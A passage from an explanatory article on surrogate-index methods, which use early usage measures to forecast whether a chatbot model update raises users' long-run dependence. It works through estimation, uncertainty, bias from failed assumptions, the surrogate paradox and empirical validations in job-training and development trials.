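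Suppose the regression on last year's users gives *b*₁ = 4 and *b*₂ = 10. Among otherwise similar users, those with one more session per day scored 4 points higher on dependence at six months, on average, and those who sought emotional support in every conversation scored 10 points higher than those who never did. For a user with three sessions a day and a support share of 0.2, the surrogates contribute 4 × 3 + 10 × 0.2 = 14 points. If the intercept *a* and the user's characteristics add another 10, the index is 24.

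The experiment shows that users of the new model open 2.8 sessions a day on average, compared with 2.5 for users of the old one. Their average support share is 0.20 instead of 0.15. The update's effects on the surrogates are therefore 0.3 and 0.05, and the forecast is

4 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 points.

This shortcut gives the same answer as predicting for each user and comparing averages, because the average of a linear equation is the equation applied to the averages. The intercept cancels when the company subtracts one group from the other. So do the prior characteristics, apart from chance differences between the groups, for which the company can adjust. In general, if *b* is the vector of coefficients on the surrogates and *d* is the vector of effects on them, the forecast is their product:

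forecast = *b*′*d* = *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + … .

One step towards agreement on one of the ten statements is worth 2.5 points, so an average increase of 1.7 points could mean that about two-thirds of users moved by one step. It could also mean that one user in twenty gained 34 points and nobody else changed, which would be much more alarming.

The regression sets the weights, so nobody has to decide how much a session matters compared with an emotional conversation. In an online tutorial, d2cml-ai applies the procedure to simulated data on a job-training programme. The outcome is the share of nine years a person spent in work, and the surrogates record whether the person had a job in each of the first six quarters. The sixth quarter has a coefficient of 0.23, while the other five have coefficients between 0.02 and 0.10. With the intercept included, the index is 0.36 for someone who worked only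 in the sixth quarter and 0.21 for someone who worked only in the first.

The coefficients describe how past users differed from one another, so they do not show what would happen if the company made someone open another session. Frequent users may have been lonelier to begin with, in which case part of the 4 points reflects loneliness. The forecast assigns the same 4 points to an extra session caused by the update, and the assumptions justify this.

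Ordinary regression produces erratic coefficients when there are dozens of early measures and many are nearly duplicates. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) consider the case where the whole effect passes through a few unobserved surrogates and the analyst sees only a large number of noisy measurements of them. They propose regularised regression, which shrinks the coefficients to limit the influence of noise.

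### The standard error

The forecast uses estimates of both the coefficients and the effects on the surrogates. Suppose the standard errors are 0.4 and 2 for the coefficients, and 0.05 and 0.01 for the effects. If all four errors are independent, the variance of the forecast is approximately the sum of four terms, one for each error.

| Source of uncertainty | Sessions per day | Emotional-support share |
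|---|---|---|
| Effect on the surrogate (from the experiment) | 4² × 0.05² = 0.0400 | 10² × 0.01² = 0.0100 |
| Coefficient (from the historical sample) | 0.3² × 0.4² = 0.0144 | 0.05² × 2² = 0.0100 |

The total variance is 0.0744, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.27. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.7 ± 1.96 × 0.27, or about 1.2 to 2.2 points. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the experiment, so adding users to it would reduce the standard error. But even with unlimited users in the experiment, the standard error would be 0.16, because the company would still be relying on last year's users for the coefficients.

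Independence is only partly realistic. The coefficients and the effects come from different people, so errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other, but the two coefficients come from the same regression and the two effects come from the same experiment. If heavy users also tend to seek more support, the errors in the effects will be positively correlated and those in the coefficients negatively correlated. With correlations of 0.5 for the effects and −0.5 for the coefficients, the standard error would be 0.29. In matrix form, the variance is *b*′*V*(*d*)*b* + *d*′*V*(*b*)*d*, where *V*(*d*) and *V*(*b*) are the covariance matrices of the estimated effects and coefficients. The company could also resample users from both data sets many times, repeat the whole calculation each time and see how much the forecast varies.

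Analysts often leave out the uncertainty in the coefficients. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect of this in simulated experiments where the long-run outcome was already known for some users. In one simulation, based on data from the advertising company Criteo, nominal 95 percent intervals that treated the coefficients as known contained the index's true value only 70 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for intervals that included the uncertainty. The omission would be less serious in the chatbot example, where it would reduce the standard error from 0.27 to 0.22.

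### Precision and what it hides

The forecast can be more precise than waiting six months and comparing the groups' scores directly. Suppose the experiment has 1,000 users in each group, and dependence scores at six months have a standard deviation of 15 points. The direct comparison would have a standard error of 15 × √(2/1000), or about 0.67, which is two and a half times the forecast's. The company would need around 6,000 users in each group for the direct comparison to match the forecast's precision.

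Comparing index values is less noisy than comparing actual six-month scores, because a person's actual score also depends on many things unrelated to the update, such as a divorce, a new job or a careless answer. The index contains only the part of the score that the surrogates and characteristics predict, so it excludes this noise. Athey and colleagues show that when the historical sample is large enough to estimate precisely how short-term measurements predict long-term outcomes, the reduction in variance depends on the average squared gap between actual and predicted outcomes.

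Because of that result, worse surrogates can give more precise forecasts. If the company chose a measure with no relation to dependence, such as how often users type in capital letters, its coefficient in a large historical sample would be almost zero. The forecast would then also be almost zero, with a tiny standard error. If surrogacy held, this forecast would be correct, because the update could affect dependence only by changing how often users type in capital letters. The precision comes from assuming surrogacy, and if that assumption is false, the narrow interval may exclude the true effect.

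*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trial of HIV drugs with 2,139 participants. The outcome was the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, per cubic millimetre of blood after 96 weeks. The surrogate was the same count after 20 weeks, which seems an excellent choice. Without assuming surrogacy, the researchers estimated that the newer treatments raised the count by 62 cells, with a standard error of 9.2. When they assumed surrogacy, the estimate fell to 31 cells and the standard error to 3.9. The 95 percent intervals, 44 to 80 and 24 to 39, do not overlap.

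The trial had recorded the 96-week count for almost two-thirds of participants, so Liu and colleagues could look for the cause of the gap between the two estimates. Among patients with similar characteristics and the same count at 20 weeks, those on the newer treatments still had about 37 more cells at 96 weeks than those on the older drug. This failure of surrogacy accounted for nearly all of the gap. A company with no six-month scores from its experiment would have only the smaller estimate and a standard error that made it look reliable.

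As with the heart drugs, more data would not help. Chen applied the index to an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers that recorded their actual purchases. The estimates were off by about 25 percent on average, and the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true effect about 7 percent of the time.

### When a straight line is not enough

Even if all three assumptions hold, the mapping may not be linear. Athey and colleagues warn in particular about interactions between surrogates and prior characteristics. Suppose a third of users were lonely before the experiment, and each extra daily session predicts 8 more points of dependence for them but only 2 for everyone else. If the number of sessions varies equally in both groups, a regression that ignores loneliness will give a coefficient of about 4. Now suppose the update adds 0.9 sessions a day for lonely users and none for the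 rest. The average effect on sessions is still 0.3, so the linear forecast of the increase in dependence from added sessions is 1.2 points. The correct figure is a third of 8 × 0.9, or 2.4 points.

The fix is to add the interaction to the regression and then predict for each user as before. Steps 2 and 3 of the procedure work for any equation, and only the shortcut of multiplying coefficients by average effects fails. The shortcut still works when prior characteristics enter the equation nonlinearly, provided they do not change the coefficients on the surrogates. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) assumes that the equation is linear in the surrogates, but not necessarily in the characteristics.

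Thresholds cause a similar problem. If dependence rises steeply only above six sessions a day, an update that takes a tenth of users from five sessions to eight does far more harm than one that adds 0.3 sessions for everybody, even though both have the same average effect on sessions. The company could let the slope change at six sessions, or use a more flexible method such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. But flexible methods need more data, and the few very heavy users in the past data may matter most.

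Binary harms, such as passing a clinical cut-off for compulsive use, call for another change. A linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, so analysts usually fit a logistic regression, which models the log odds of harm as a linear function of the surrogates. An increase of 0.5 in the log odds raises a 1 percent risk to 1.6 percent, but a 20 percent risk to 29 percent. The forecast therefore depends on which users the update affects, so the company should predict each user's risk and then average the risks, rather than predict the risk of an average user.

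### Other ways to estimate the effect

The linear index relies on a good model of the outcome. Athey and colleagues describe an alternative that uses the surrogate score, the probability that a user in the experiment had the new model, given the user's surrogates and characteristics. The analyst gives more weight to the recorded outcomes of past users who behaved like users of the new model, and doesn't predict anyone's outcome.

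For example, suppose the only surrogate is whether someone is a heavy user, and the two groups in the experiment are equal in size. Heavy users make up 40 percent of the new-model group and 30 percent of the old-model group. Among past users, heavy users averaged 30 points of dependence and light users averaged 20. The forecast is that the new model raises average dependence by (0.40 − 0.30) × (30 − 20) = 1 point.

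In the experiment, four of every seven heavy users and six of every 13 light users have the new model, so their scores are 4/7 and 6/13. These scores can be used to weight a sample of 100 past users, 35 heavy and 65 light. Each heavy user counts as 4/7 of a person in the new-model average and 3/7 in the old-model average, and each light user counts as 6/13 and 7/13. The new-model average then contains the equivalent of 20 heavy and 30 light users and is 24 points, while the old-model average contains the equivalent of 15 heavy and 35 light users and is 23. The difference is again 1 point. If the mix of users in the historical sample differed from that in the experiment, the analyst would apply further weights to correct for it.

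The surrogate score protects against an outcome equation with the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a relationship that has a threshold. But it requires good estimates of two probabilities: that a user had the new model, and that a user belongs to the experiment rather than the historical sample. It also becomes unstable if only a few past users resemble those in the experiment, because those few then get very large weights.

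A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches by adding a correction to the index, based on the prediction errors for past users. Suppose the outcome equation in the last example wrongly predicts 28 points for heavy users. The index alone would then give 0.10 × (28 − 20) = 0.8 points. But past heavy users scored 2 points more than predicted, and heavy use is 10 percentage points more common with the new model, so the correction adds 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 points, which gives the correct forecast of 1 point. The estimator works if either the outcome equation or the probabilities are right. If the outcome equation is right, the prediction errors average zero, so mistakes in the probabilities don't bias the forecast, and if the probabilities are right, the correction removes the outcome equation's error.

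Anyone who implements this estimator should check which version of the formula they have. An earlier version of the paper by Athey and colleagues contained a mistake in the influence function, which describes how each person's data affect the estimate. The mistake carried over to the paper's limit on how precise any estimator could be. Chen and Ritzwoller derived the correct versions, which the published paper adopts and credits to them. The mistake did not affect the linear forecast, which does not use the influence function.

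Chen and Ritzwoller also show how to use machine learning for the component models. They use cross-fitting, which means splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with models fitted on the others, so no one's own outcome influences their prediction. They tested the estimator on simulated data modelled on 854 households in an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan. It was about as accurate as plain regression on the surrogates when the outcome was household assets. When the outcome was household consumption, its bias was much smaller than the regression's, but its typical error was similar. With some of the machine-learning models, the confidence intervals missed the true effect too often, largely because the estimates were biased.

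Double robustness protects against errors in fitting the models, but not against failures of surrogacy or comparability. Athey and colleagues prove that with correct component models and enough data, all three estimators converge on the same number whether or not these assumptions are true, so agreement between the estimators is not evidence that the assumptions hold. In the HIV trial, an estimator that imposed surrogacy would have missed half the effect however carefully the analysts had fitted it.

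*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) notes that an analyst can build the plain index once and apply it separately to each experiment, whereas the doubly robust method requires the raw historical data for every new treatment. This is an advantage for a company that updates its chatbot every ten weeks, because the team running the experiments would need only the fitted equation, not past users' answers about their dependence. The company could reasonably start with the linear index, then repeat the forecast with a more flexible equation or the doubly robust estimator. If the forecasts differ by much more than their standard errors, the company should look for interactions, thresholds or gaps in overlap before relying on any of them.

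## How the forecast goes wrong when surrogacy fails

The forecast of 1.7 points depends on surrogacy, and a diagram shows how that assumption can fail. Each arrow in the diagram runs from a factor to something it influences. When surrogacy holds, one arrow runs from the model to the surrogates and another from the surrogates to dependence at six months. Nothing else connects the three, apart from characteristics that the company has recorded.

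### A direct effect on harm

Surrogacy fails if the model also affects dependence directly, without going through the surrogates. For instance, the new version might make decisions that the old one handed back to the user. People could then slowly lose confidence in their own judgement while opening the chatbot as often as before and for the same purposes. The forecast would leave out this effect.

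Some direct effects distort a forecast more than others. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a cancer treatment with a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. If that risk is unrelated to the treatment's effect on the surrogate, a larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict a larger gain in survival. But if the risk grows in proportion to the benefit, patients may not live any longer however much the surrogate improves. Similarly, if a company were choosing between several candidate models and the direct effect was the same for all of them, the forecasts would still rank them correctly.

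### A common cause of use and harm

Surrogacy can fail even when the update affects the harm only through the surrogates. This happens when something the company has not measured, such as loneliness, influences both the surrogates and the harm.

In an invented case, half of all users are lonely and the only surrogate is whether someone is a heavy user. With the old model, 60 percent of lonely users and 20 percent of the others use the chatbot heavily. The new model raises both figures by 20 percentage points. A light user who is not lonely scores 10 points on dependence at six months. Heavy use adds 6 points and loneliness adds 24. The new model does harm only by turning 20 percent of users into heavy users, so its true effect on average dependence is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points.

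| | Lonely, old model | Average dependence, old model | Lonely, new model | Average dependence, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 75% | 34 | 67% | 32 |
| Light users | 33% | 18 | 25% | 16 |

Among both heavy and light users, people with the new model score 2 points lower on dependence than people with the old one. Surrogacy therefore fails, because a user's model still predicts dependence once we know how much that person uses the chatbot. The averages are lower because the update brought people who are not lonely into the heavy group and moved lonely people out of the light group, not because it made anyone less dependent. Statisticians call heavy use a collider because both the model and loneliness affect it. Random assignment makes the model and loneliness unrelated, but they become related when we compare only people with the same level of use.

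Past users all had the old model, and the heavy users among them scored 16 points higher than the light users. The company would therefore forecast an effect of 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 points, more than two and a half times the true effect. If it had asked everyone about loneliness beforehand and included the answers in the regression, the coefficient on heavy use would have been 6, and the forecast would have been the correct 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points.

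Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, call this situation "exceedingly commonplace". In their example, people with more free time both watch more streaming video and are more likely to keep their subscription. A forecast based on viewing then exaggerates how much a change to the service will improve retention.

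### The size of the error

Athey and colleagues derive formulas for the error, which they define as the true effect minus the forecast. The formulas need four averages and two probabilities. All of them can vary with prior characteristics *X*, and all except *p* can also vary with the surrogates *S*:

- *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average long-run harm among users in the experiment who have the new and the old model, respectively;
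- *g* is the average for all users in the experiment, and *m* is the average for past users, which is the short-to-long mapping;
- *r* is the surrogate score, the probability that a user has the new model given *S* and *X*;
- *p* is the same probability given *X* alone, which is ½ if the company splits users evenly.

If comparability holds but surrogacy does not, the error is

surrogacy bias = E[ (*m*₁ − *m*₀) × *r*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) ],

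where E is the average over users in the experiment. The first factor is the difference in harm between users of the two models who have the same surrogates. It is zero if surrogacy holds. The second factor is a weight that depends on how well the surrogates reveal which model a person has. With an even split, the weight is 1 where both models are equally common and close to 0 where nearly everyone has the same model. The reason for the low weight is that if some pattern of use occurs only with the new model, comparability alone guarantees that past users with that pattern fared just as these users will.

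If surrogacy holds but comparability does not, the error is

comparability bias = E[ (*g* − *m*) × (*r* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) ].

The first factor is the error in the mapping, the gap between how current users with given surrogates will fare and how past users with the same surrogates fared. The second factor shows whether those surrogates are more common with the new model or the old one. If the update does not change the surrogates, *r* equals *p* everywhere and errors in the mapping do not bias the estimated difference between the two groups. A mapping that is 5 points too low for everybody does not bias it either, because the error cancels when the company subtracts one group from the other. Errors bias the estimate when they differ between the patterns of use that the update encourages and those it discourages. A new model may cause such errors by changing what a pattern of use leads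 to.

When both assumptions fail, the total error is the sum of the surrogacy bias and the comparability bias. The loneliness example has both. In the experiment, three-fifths of heavy users and two-fifths of light users have the new model, so the weight in the first formula is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.96 for both groups. The surrogacy bias is therefore −2 × 0.96 = −1.92 points. Comparability also fails, because loneliness is slightly less common among both heavy and light users in the experiment than it was among past users in the same group. This adds −0.08 points. The total is −2 points, which equals the true effect of 1.2 minus the forecast of 3.2.

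Even when both assumptions fail, the difference in the average index is still the update's true effect on the index, because the company assigned the models at random. In the example with two surrogates, the new model makes people behave more like past users who went on to score 1.7 points higher. That could justify a closer look at the update, but it is not an estimate of how much harm the update will do.

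### The surrogate paradox

A forecast can also have the wrong sign. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can make an outcome worse even when it improves a surrogate that itself improves the outcome. They named this the surrogate paradox and found that it can occur even with surrogates that meet several of the formal criteria statisticians had proposed. According to a survey by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between surrogate and outcome does not generally guarantee that a treatment will move both in the same direction.

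A direct effect can easily produce the paradox if the treatment helps through the surrogate but does greater harm in some other way. The paradox can also arise without a direct effect. Suppose an update makes a model answer practical questions faster and chat more warmly. The four-fifths of users who are not lonely open one fewer session a day because they get what they need sooner, while the lonely fifth open one more. Each daily session adds half a point of dependence for users who are not lonely and 8 points for those who are.

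On average, users open 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 fewer sessions a day, which looks like an improvement. The average extra session adds 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 2 points of dependence. If loneliness was unrelated to how much people used the old model, the historical regression will give this same coefficient, and the company will forecast that dependence falls by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. In fact, dependence falls by half a point for four-fifths of users and rises by 8 points for the rest, so the average rises by 1.2 points. Bibaut and colleagues describe a similar case in streaming, where a change greatly increases viewing among subscribers who were unlikely to leave anyway and slightly reduces it among those about to cancel.

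*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with better surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes under either treatment. The new treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate in the right direction, because the average can improve even when a group gets worse. And among people with the same surrogate value, those who get the new treatment must have outcomes at least as good as those who don't.

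A company can check the second condition in its experiment. If the average number of sessions falls but more people open a dozen or more a day, the condition fails, and the company should find out who those people are. The company can't check the third condition, because that would require long-run outcomes for users of the new model.

### How wrong the forecast could be

The data cannot show whether surrogacy holds, so a cautious analyst might drop the assumption and ask which effects remain possible. Athey and colleagues prove that if the outcome has no upper or lower limit, every effect remains possible, even when comparability holds. The same is true if surrogacy holds and comparability does not.

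For a binary harm, such as passing a clinical cut-off for compulsive use, the range of possible effects is finite but usually very wide. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and have identical surrogates, so the forecast effect is zero, and the mapping predicts harm for 20 percent of users. Without surrogacy, all the harmed users might be in the new model's group, giving a rate of 40 percent there and zero in the other group. The reverse is also possible, so the true effect could be anywhere from −40 to +40 percentage points. These bounds are sharp, meaning that the data are consistent with every value between them.

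If we drop the comparability assumption instead, the range of possible effects depends on how much the update changes the surrogates. In the loneliness example, the new model turned 20 percent of users into heavy users. If surrogacy had held, the update could have changed the proportion of people harmed by at most 20 percentage points in either direction, however misleading the historical sample was.

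To get a narrower range, the company has to limit how badly surrogacy might fail. Suppose it is willing to assume that the direct effect is at most *c* points in either direction for users with any given surrogates and characteristics. The true effect then lies within

forecast ± *c* × E[ *r*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) ].

The company can estimate the average weight from its experiment by fitting a model that uses the surrogates and prior characteristics to predict which version a user has. If the weight is 0.9 and *c* = 1, the forecast of 1.7 points becomes a range of 0.8 to 2.6. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors of 0.27 to allow for sampling error widens the range to roughly 0.3 to 3.1.

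The company can also calculate how large a direct effect would cancel the forecast, which is 1.7 / 0.9, or about 1.9 points. If the new model reduced dependence by 1.9 points in ways the surrogates did not capture, the update would have no overall effect. An equally large increase that they did not capture would make the true effect 3.4 points, double the forecast. The average score on the ten-statement questionnaire would change by 1.9 points if three-quarters of users moved one step on one statement.

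That is a small change, and direct effects of this relative size occur. In the trial of HIV drugs, the 20-week cell count missed 37 cells of the effect, more than the forecast of 31. The break-even figure is also slightly too high, because the formula assumes comparability. If every past user had the old model, their scores contain none of the new model's direct effect, and the forecast misses all of it instead of nine-tenths. A direct effect of 1.7 points would then cancel the forecast.

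The company cannot use a statistical procedure to choose *c* from these two samples. It would have to justify a value based on what it changed in the model, or on earlier cases where someone observed both the surrogates and the outcome.

### More surrogates

The most obvious remedy for a direct effect is to measure the variables it passes through. Athey and colleagues give the example of a school programme that raises wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills. Adding measures of language and social skills to a mathematics score may capture all three routes. When the true surrogate is hard to observe, using several imperfect measures of it generally leaves less bias than using one, though it may not eliminate the bias.

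Recording additional measures also protects against updates that change a surrogate without changing what it normally reflects. Athey and colleagues describe an online shop that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. In the past, people clicked because they were interested in the product. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who aren't, so the forecast is far too high unless the shop also records how long they stay on its website. Similarly, a chatbot that started sending daily reminders might get more sessions from people who were no more attached to it than before. A survey question about how much they would miss the chatbot could show that their attachment hadn't grown.

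A company should not choose extra measures simply because they improve the prediction. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, simulated an outcome that depended on two hidden factors, only one of which the treatment changed. In one version, the predictive model had a perfect measure of the factor that the treatment changed and a poor measure of the other, and in a second version this was reversed. The model explained about 51 percent of the variation in outcomes both times, but the bias in the estimated treatment effect was 0.010 in the first version and 0.529 in the second. For the chatbot, age and long-standing habits might predict dependence very well without helping to estimate the update's effect.

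Adding surrogates has limits, some of them practical. Because both samples must contain the same measures, the company cannot add a survey question this month and use it in this month's forecast. The more measures it uses, the more likely some users in the experiment will have a combination of values that no past user had. Extra surrogates also help with an unmeasured common cause only to the extent that they contain information about it.

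### Two imperfect measures of the common cause

People's answers about whether they are lonely are a noisy measure of loneliness, so a regression that includes them adjusts for only part of it. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, show how to improve the adjustment with two such measures, which they call proxies. The historical sample must include both proxies, but the experimental sample needs only the first. In the chatbot case, past users might have answered two short loneliness questionnaires on different days, and users in the experiment only the first of these. Because the errors in the two sets of answers are unrelated, whatever the answers have in common reflects loneliness. In the linear version, the analyst uses the second questionnaire, the surrogates and the characteristics to predict the answers to the first questionnaire, then uses that prediction in the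 regression in place of the raw answers.

Hung and Chen tested this on Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young Americans that researchers had evaluated with a randomised trial. They split the participants into two halves at random, so comparability held by design, and then hid the long-run outcome in one half and the treatment in the other. The long-run outcome was weekly earnings in the fourth year, and the surrogates were earnings and employment in the second and third years.

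| Estimate of the effect on weekly earnings | Dollars | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 15.30 | 5.49 |
| Standard surrogate index | 7.05 | 3.70 |
| Standard index with the proxies as ordinary variables | 7.30 | 3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | 16.43 | 7.92 |

The standard index found less than half of the effect. Hung and Chen attribute this to trainees earning less at first because they were in class instead of at work. Low early earnings can be a sign of investment in the future, but in past data they were more often a sign of low ability, which also lowers later earnings. Confounding made the forecast too small here and too large in the streaming and loneliness examples, so a company cannot assume that its forecast errs on the side of caution.

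The proximal index came much closer to the trial's result, but its standard error was more than twice that of the standard index and larger than the trial's own. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 dollars. The proximal index saves time, but in this case it lacked the precision that makes the standard index attractive.

The method also replaces one untestable assumption with others. The proxies in this test were a high-school equivalency certificate and having English as a mother tongue. Mother tongue must be unrelated to later earnings once we know a person's early work record, recorded characteristics and unobserved ability, which is doubtful if employers pay more for fluent English. The proximal index also still assumes that training has no direct effect on later earnings. Hung and Chen checked this using the hidden outcomes. Among participants with the same surrogates,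 those offered training earned 8.60 dollars a week more. Adjusting for ability changed the difference to −0.13 dollars, but the standard error of 9.47 is too large to rule out a direct effect as big as the original gap.

### Past experiments as instruments

A company that runs many experiments has another way to separate the effect of heavy use from the effect of loneliness. In each past experiment, random assignment changed how much people used the product, and that change was unrelated to how lonely they were. Suppose in the loneliness example, experiments that raised the proportion of heavy users by 10 percentage points also raised average dependence by 0.6 points. This implies that heavy use adds 6 points, which is the true figure, while comparing individual users would suggest 16. Economists call a randomly assigned change used in this way an instrument.

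Bibaut and colleagues, who work at Netflix, adapted the idea to large numbers of small experiments. With only 30 people in each group, one group may get several extra lonely people by chance. This raises both heavy use and dependence in that group, which pulls the estimate back towards 16. Their method splits each group in half and multiplies the average prediction error in one half by the average error in the other. Chance differences in how many lonely people each half contains are unrelated, so their effects average out over many experiments. They tested the method on simulated data.

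This remedy needs long-run outcomes from many past experiments, which must have changed the surrogates in enough ways to cover the new update's effects. Its basic form also assumes that there is no direct effect. An extension covers cases where some early measures can stand in for the missing route, but it requires further assumptions about those measures. The paper's main example also assumes that the effects of use and of the unmeasured cause add together. An extra session would then have to do the same harm to lonely people as to everyone else, which was not true in the example of the surrogate paradox.

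### Historical data that record the treatment

The remedies so far can do little about a direct effect that no early measure detects. To estimate such an effect, the company needs long-run outcomes for people who had the treatment. In 2020, Athey, Chetty and Imbens proposed a method in which the historical sample includes the treatment as well as the surrogates and the outcome, so the analyst no longer needs to assume surrogacy.

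Past users chose the treatment for themselves, which can bias a comparison between those who took it and those who did not. Suppose a chatbot has long offered an optional memory feature, and people who switched it on are 5 points more reliant on the chatbot after two weeks than those who did not. If a new experiment shows that the feature itself adds only 2 points, the other 3 must come from differences between the people who switch it on and those who don't. The analyst uses this short-run bias to correct the historical comparison at six months.

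Any such correction needs an assumption that connects the two dates. The 2020 method uses one called latent unconfoundedness. As Chen and Ritzwoller state it, people's choice of treatment must be unrelated to their potential long-run outcomes once we account for their potential short-run outcomes and prior characteristics. For the memory feature, this means that whatever made people switch it on has to show up fully in how they fare over the first two weeks. The assumption fails in an example from *Long-Term Individual Causal Effect Estimation via Identifiable Latent Representation Learning* (2025), where drivers' household expenses may also affect whether they stay in the job long-term.

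Other researchers have proposed different assumptions. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data for Identification and Estimation* (2022) considers, among others, the assumption that the bias is the same for short-run and long-run outcomes. If people with the memory feature scored 7 points higher on the same scale at six months, the analyst would subtract the same 3 points and estimate an effect of 4. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) allows for unmeasured causes that keep affecting people over the long run and uses several short-run outcomes to correct for them.

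The main obstacle for a model update is that nobody has used the new version for six months, so no historical sample can include its users. A company could apply these methods to a feature that some users already have, such as memory or a voice mode, but with a newly trained model it would first have to wait for the outcomes it wanted to forecast.

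## How well the method has done where the long run was later observed

Formulas for bias show how a forecast can go wrong, but not how large the errors usually are. To measure this, researchers take a finished long-run experiment, hide its later results, forecast them from the early ones and compare the forecasts with the actual results. They have done this mainly for job programmes, anti-poverty schemes and online products.

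### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on data from GAIN (Greater Avenues to Independence), a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial had assigned people to the programme or to a control group, and records covered their employment and earnings for 36 quarters (nine years). Athey and colleagues treated the 5,445 participants in Riverside as the experimental sample and set aside their long-run outcomes. For the historical sample, they used 13,725 people from the trial's sites in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and removed the information about who had been in the programme. Riverside urged people to take any job they could get, while the other sites put more effort into training.

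The long-run outcome was the share of the 36 quarters in which a person worked. In Riverside, the programme raised this share by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. For comparison, the researchers also calculated a naive forecast, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue for all nine years.

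| Quarters of early data | Naive forecast (points) | Surrogate index (points) | Gap between treated and control participants with the same surrogates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | −0.5 |

With six quarters of data, the surrogate index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, and its standard error was half that of the full experiment. The naive forecast was almost twice the true effect, because the programme got people into work quickly and its advantage then faded. For earnings, the true effect was 249 dollars a quarter, while the six-quarter index gave 239 and the naive forecast gave 327.

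A shorter window would have given a much worse forecast. The index captured only a sixth of the effect with one quarter of data, and about two-thirds with three quarters of data. Longer windows did better because the gap in the last column of the table, which would be zero if surrogacy held, was large after one quarter but too small to distinguish from zero after six. But Athey and colleagues could calculate these gaps only because they had the nine-year outcomes. An analyst in the second year of the programme would not have known that three quarters were too few and six were enough.

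Even at six quarters, the evidence for surrogacy is not conclusive. The gap of 0.4 points has a standard error of 0.8, so the data are consistent with a direct effect of up to about 2 points, almost a third of the total. Comparability clearly failed, since employment over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower among Riverside participants than among people elsewhere with the same surrogates and characteristics (t = −3.0). The forecast was probably still close because most of this error was the same for the treatment and control groups and cancelled out.

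Without the two assumptions, the early data barely constrain the estimate of the long-run effect. When Athey and colleagues dropped surrogacy, the effect could lie anywhere between −18.6 and 12.4 points. When they dropped comparability instead, the range was −7.6 to 19.4 points. Both ranges include negative effects, so the programme could have put people out of work.

The test was also easier than most forecasting problems, because the outcome included the surrogates. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average, and the programme's effect in those quarters contributes almost 2 of the 6.4 points. Over the remaining 30 quarters, the true effect was 5.3 points and the forecast was 5.0, which is still very good. But this was a forecast of employment from earlier employment, whereas the chatbot company wants to predict questionnaire answers from the number and type of conversations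 people have.

### Nine trials in developing countries

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran the same kind of test on nine randomised trials that followed people for 5 to 20 years. The programmes included cash transfers in Mexico, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. For each trial, they fitted a prediction model to the control group and used it to forecast outcomes for both groups. Because the historical and experimental data came from the same trial, comparability was much more likely to hold than it would be in practice.

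All five prediction methods gave forecasts that were too low on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome, whether or not they used people's characteristics from before treatment. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, so the forecasts missed about half to two-thirds of it on average. Individual forecasts also varied widely, and even the best method had a root mean squared error of 0.10, about as large as the average effect.

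The forecasts underestimated large effects the most. Across the nine trials, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations corresponded to a forecast of about 0.09. Bernard and colleagues think the surrogates missed some of the ways the programmes worked. Deworming, for example, might raise a child's later income by improving schooling and social skills, but of the two, the surveys recorded only schooling.

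They also blame the prediction models, whose forecasts for individuals clustered too closely around the average. This explanation is less convincing, because even a perfect surrogate index varies less than the actual outcome, and that alone does not bias the estimated effect.

The choice of method made little difference. Bernard and colleagues designed a new method, the M-lasso, which keeps early measures that predict either the outcome or which group a person was in. Without prior characteristics, its root mean squared error was 0.102, compared with 0.105 for ordinary regression on all the surrogates and 0.110 for regression on the single best one. Adding prior characteristics made the M-lasso's bias slightly worse. The researchers suspect that leaving them out creates an upward bias that happens to offset part of the downward bias, and they advise against relying on that offset.

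An analyst could not have identified the bad forecasts from how well the model fitted the historical data. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes in that data ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 and had no clear relationship with the error in the estimated effect.

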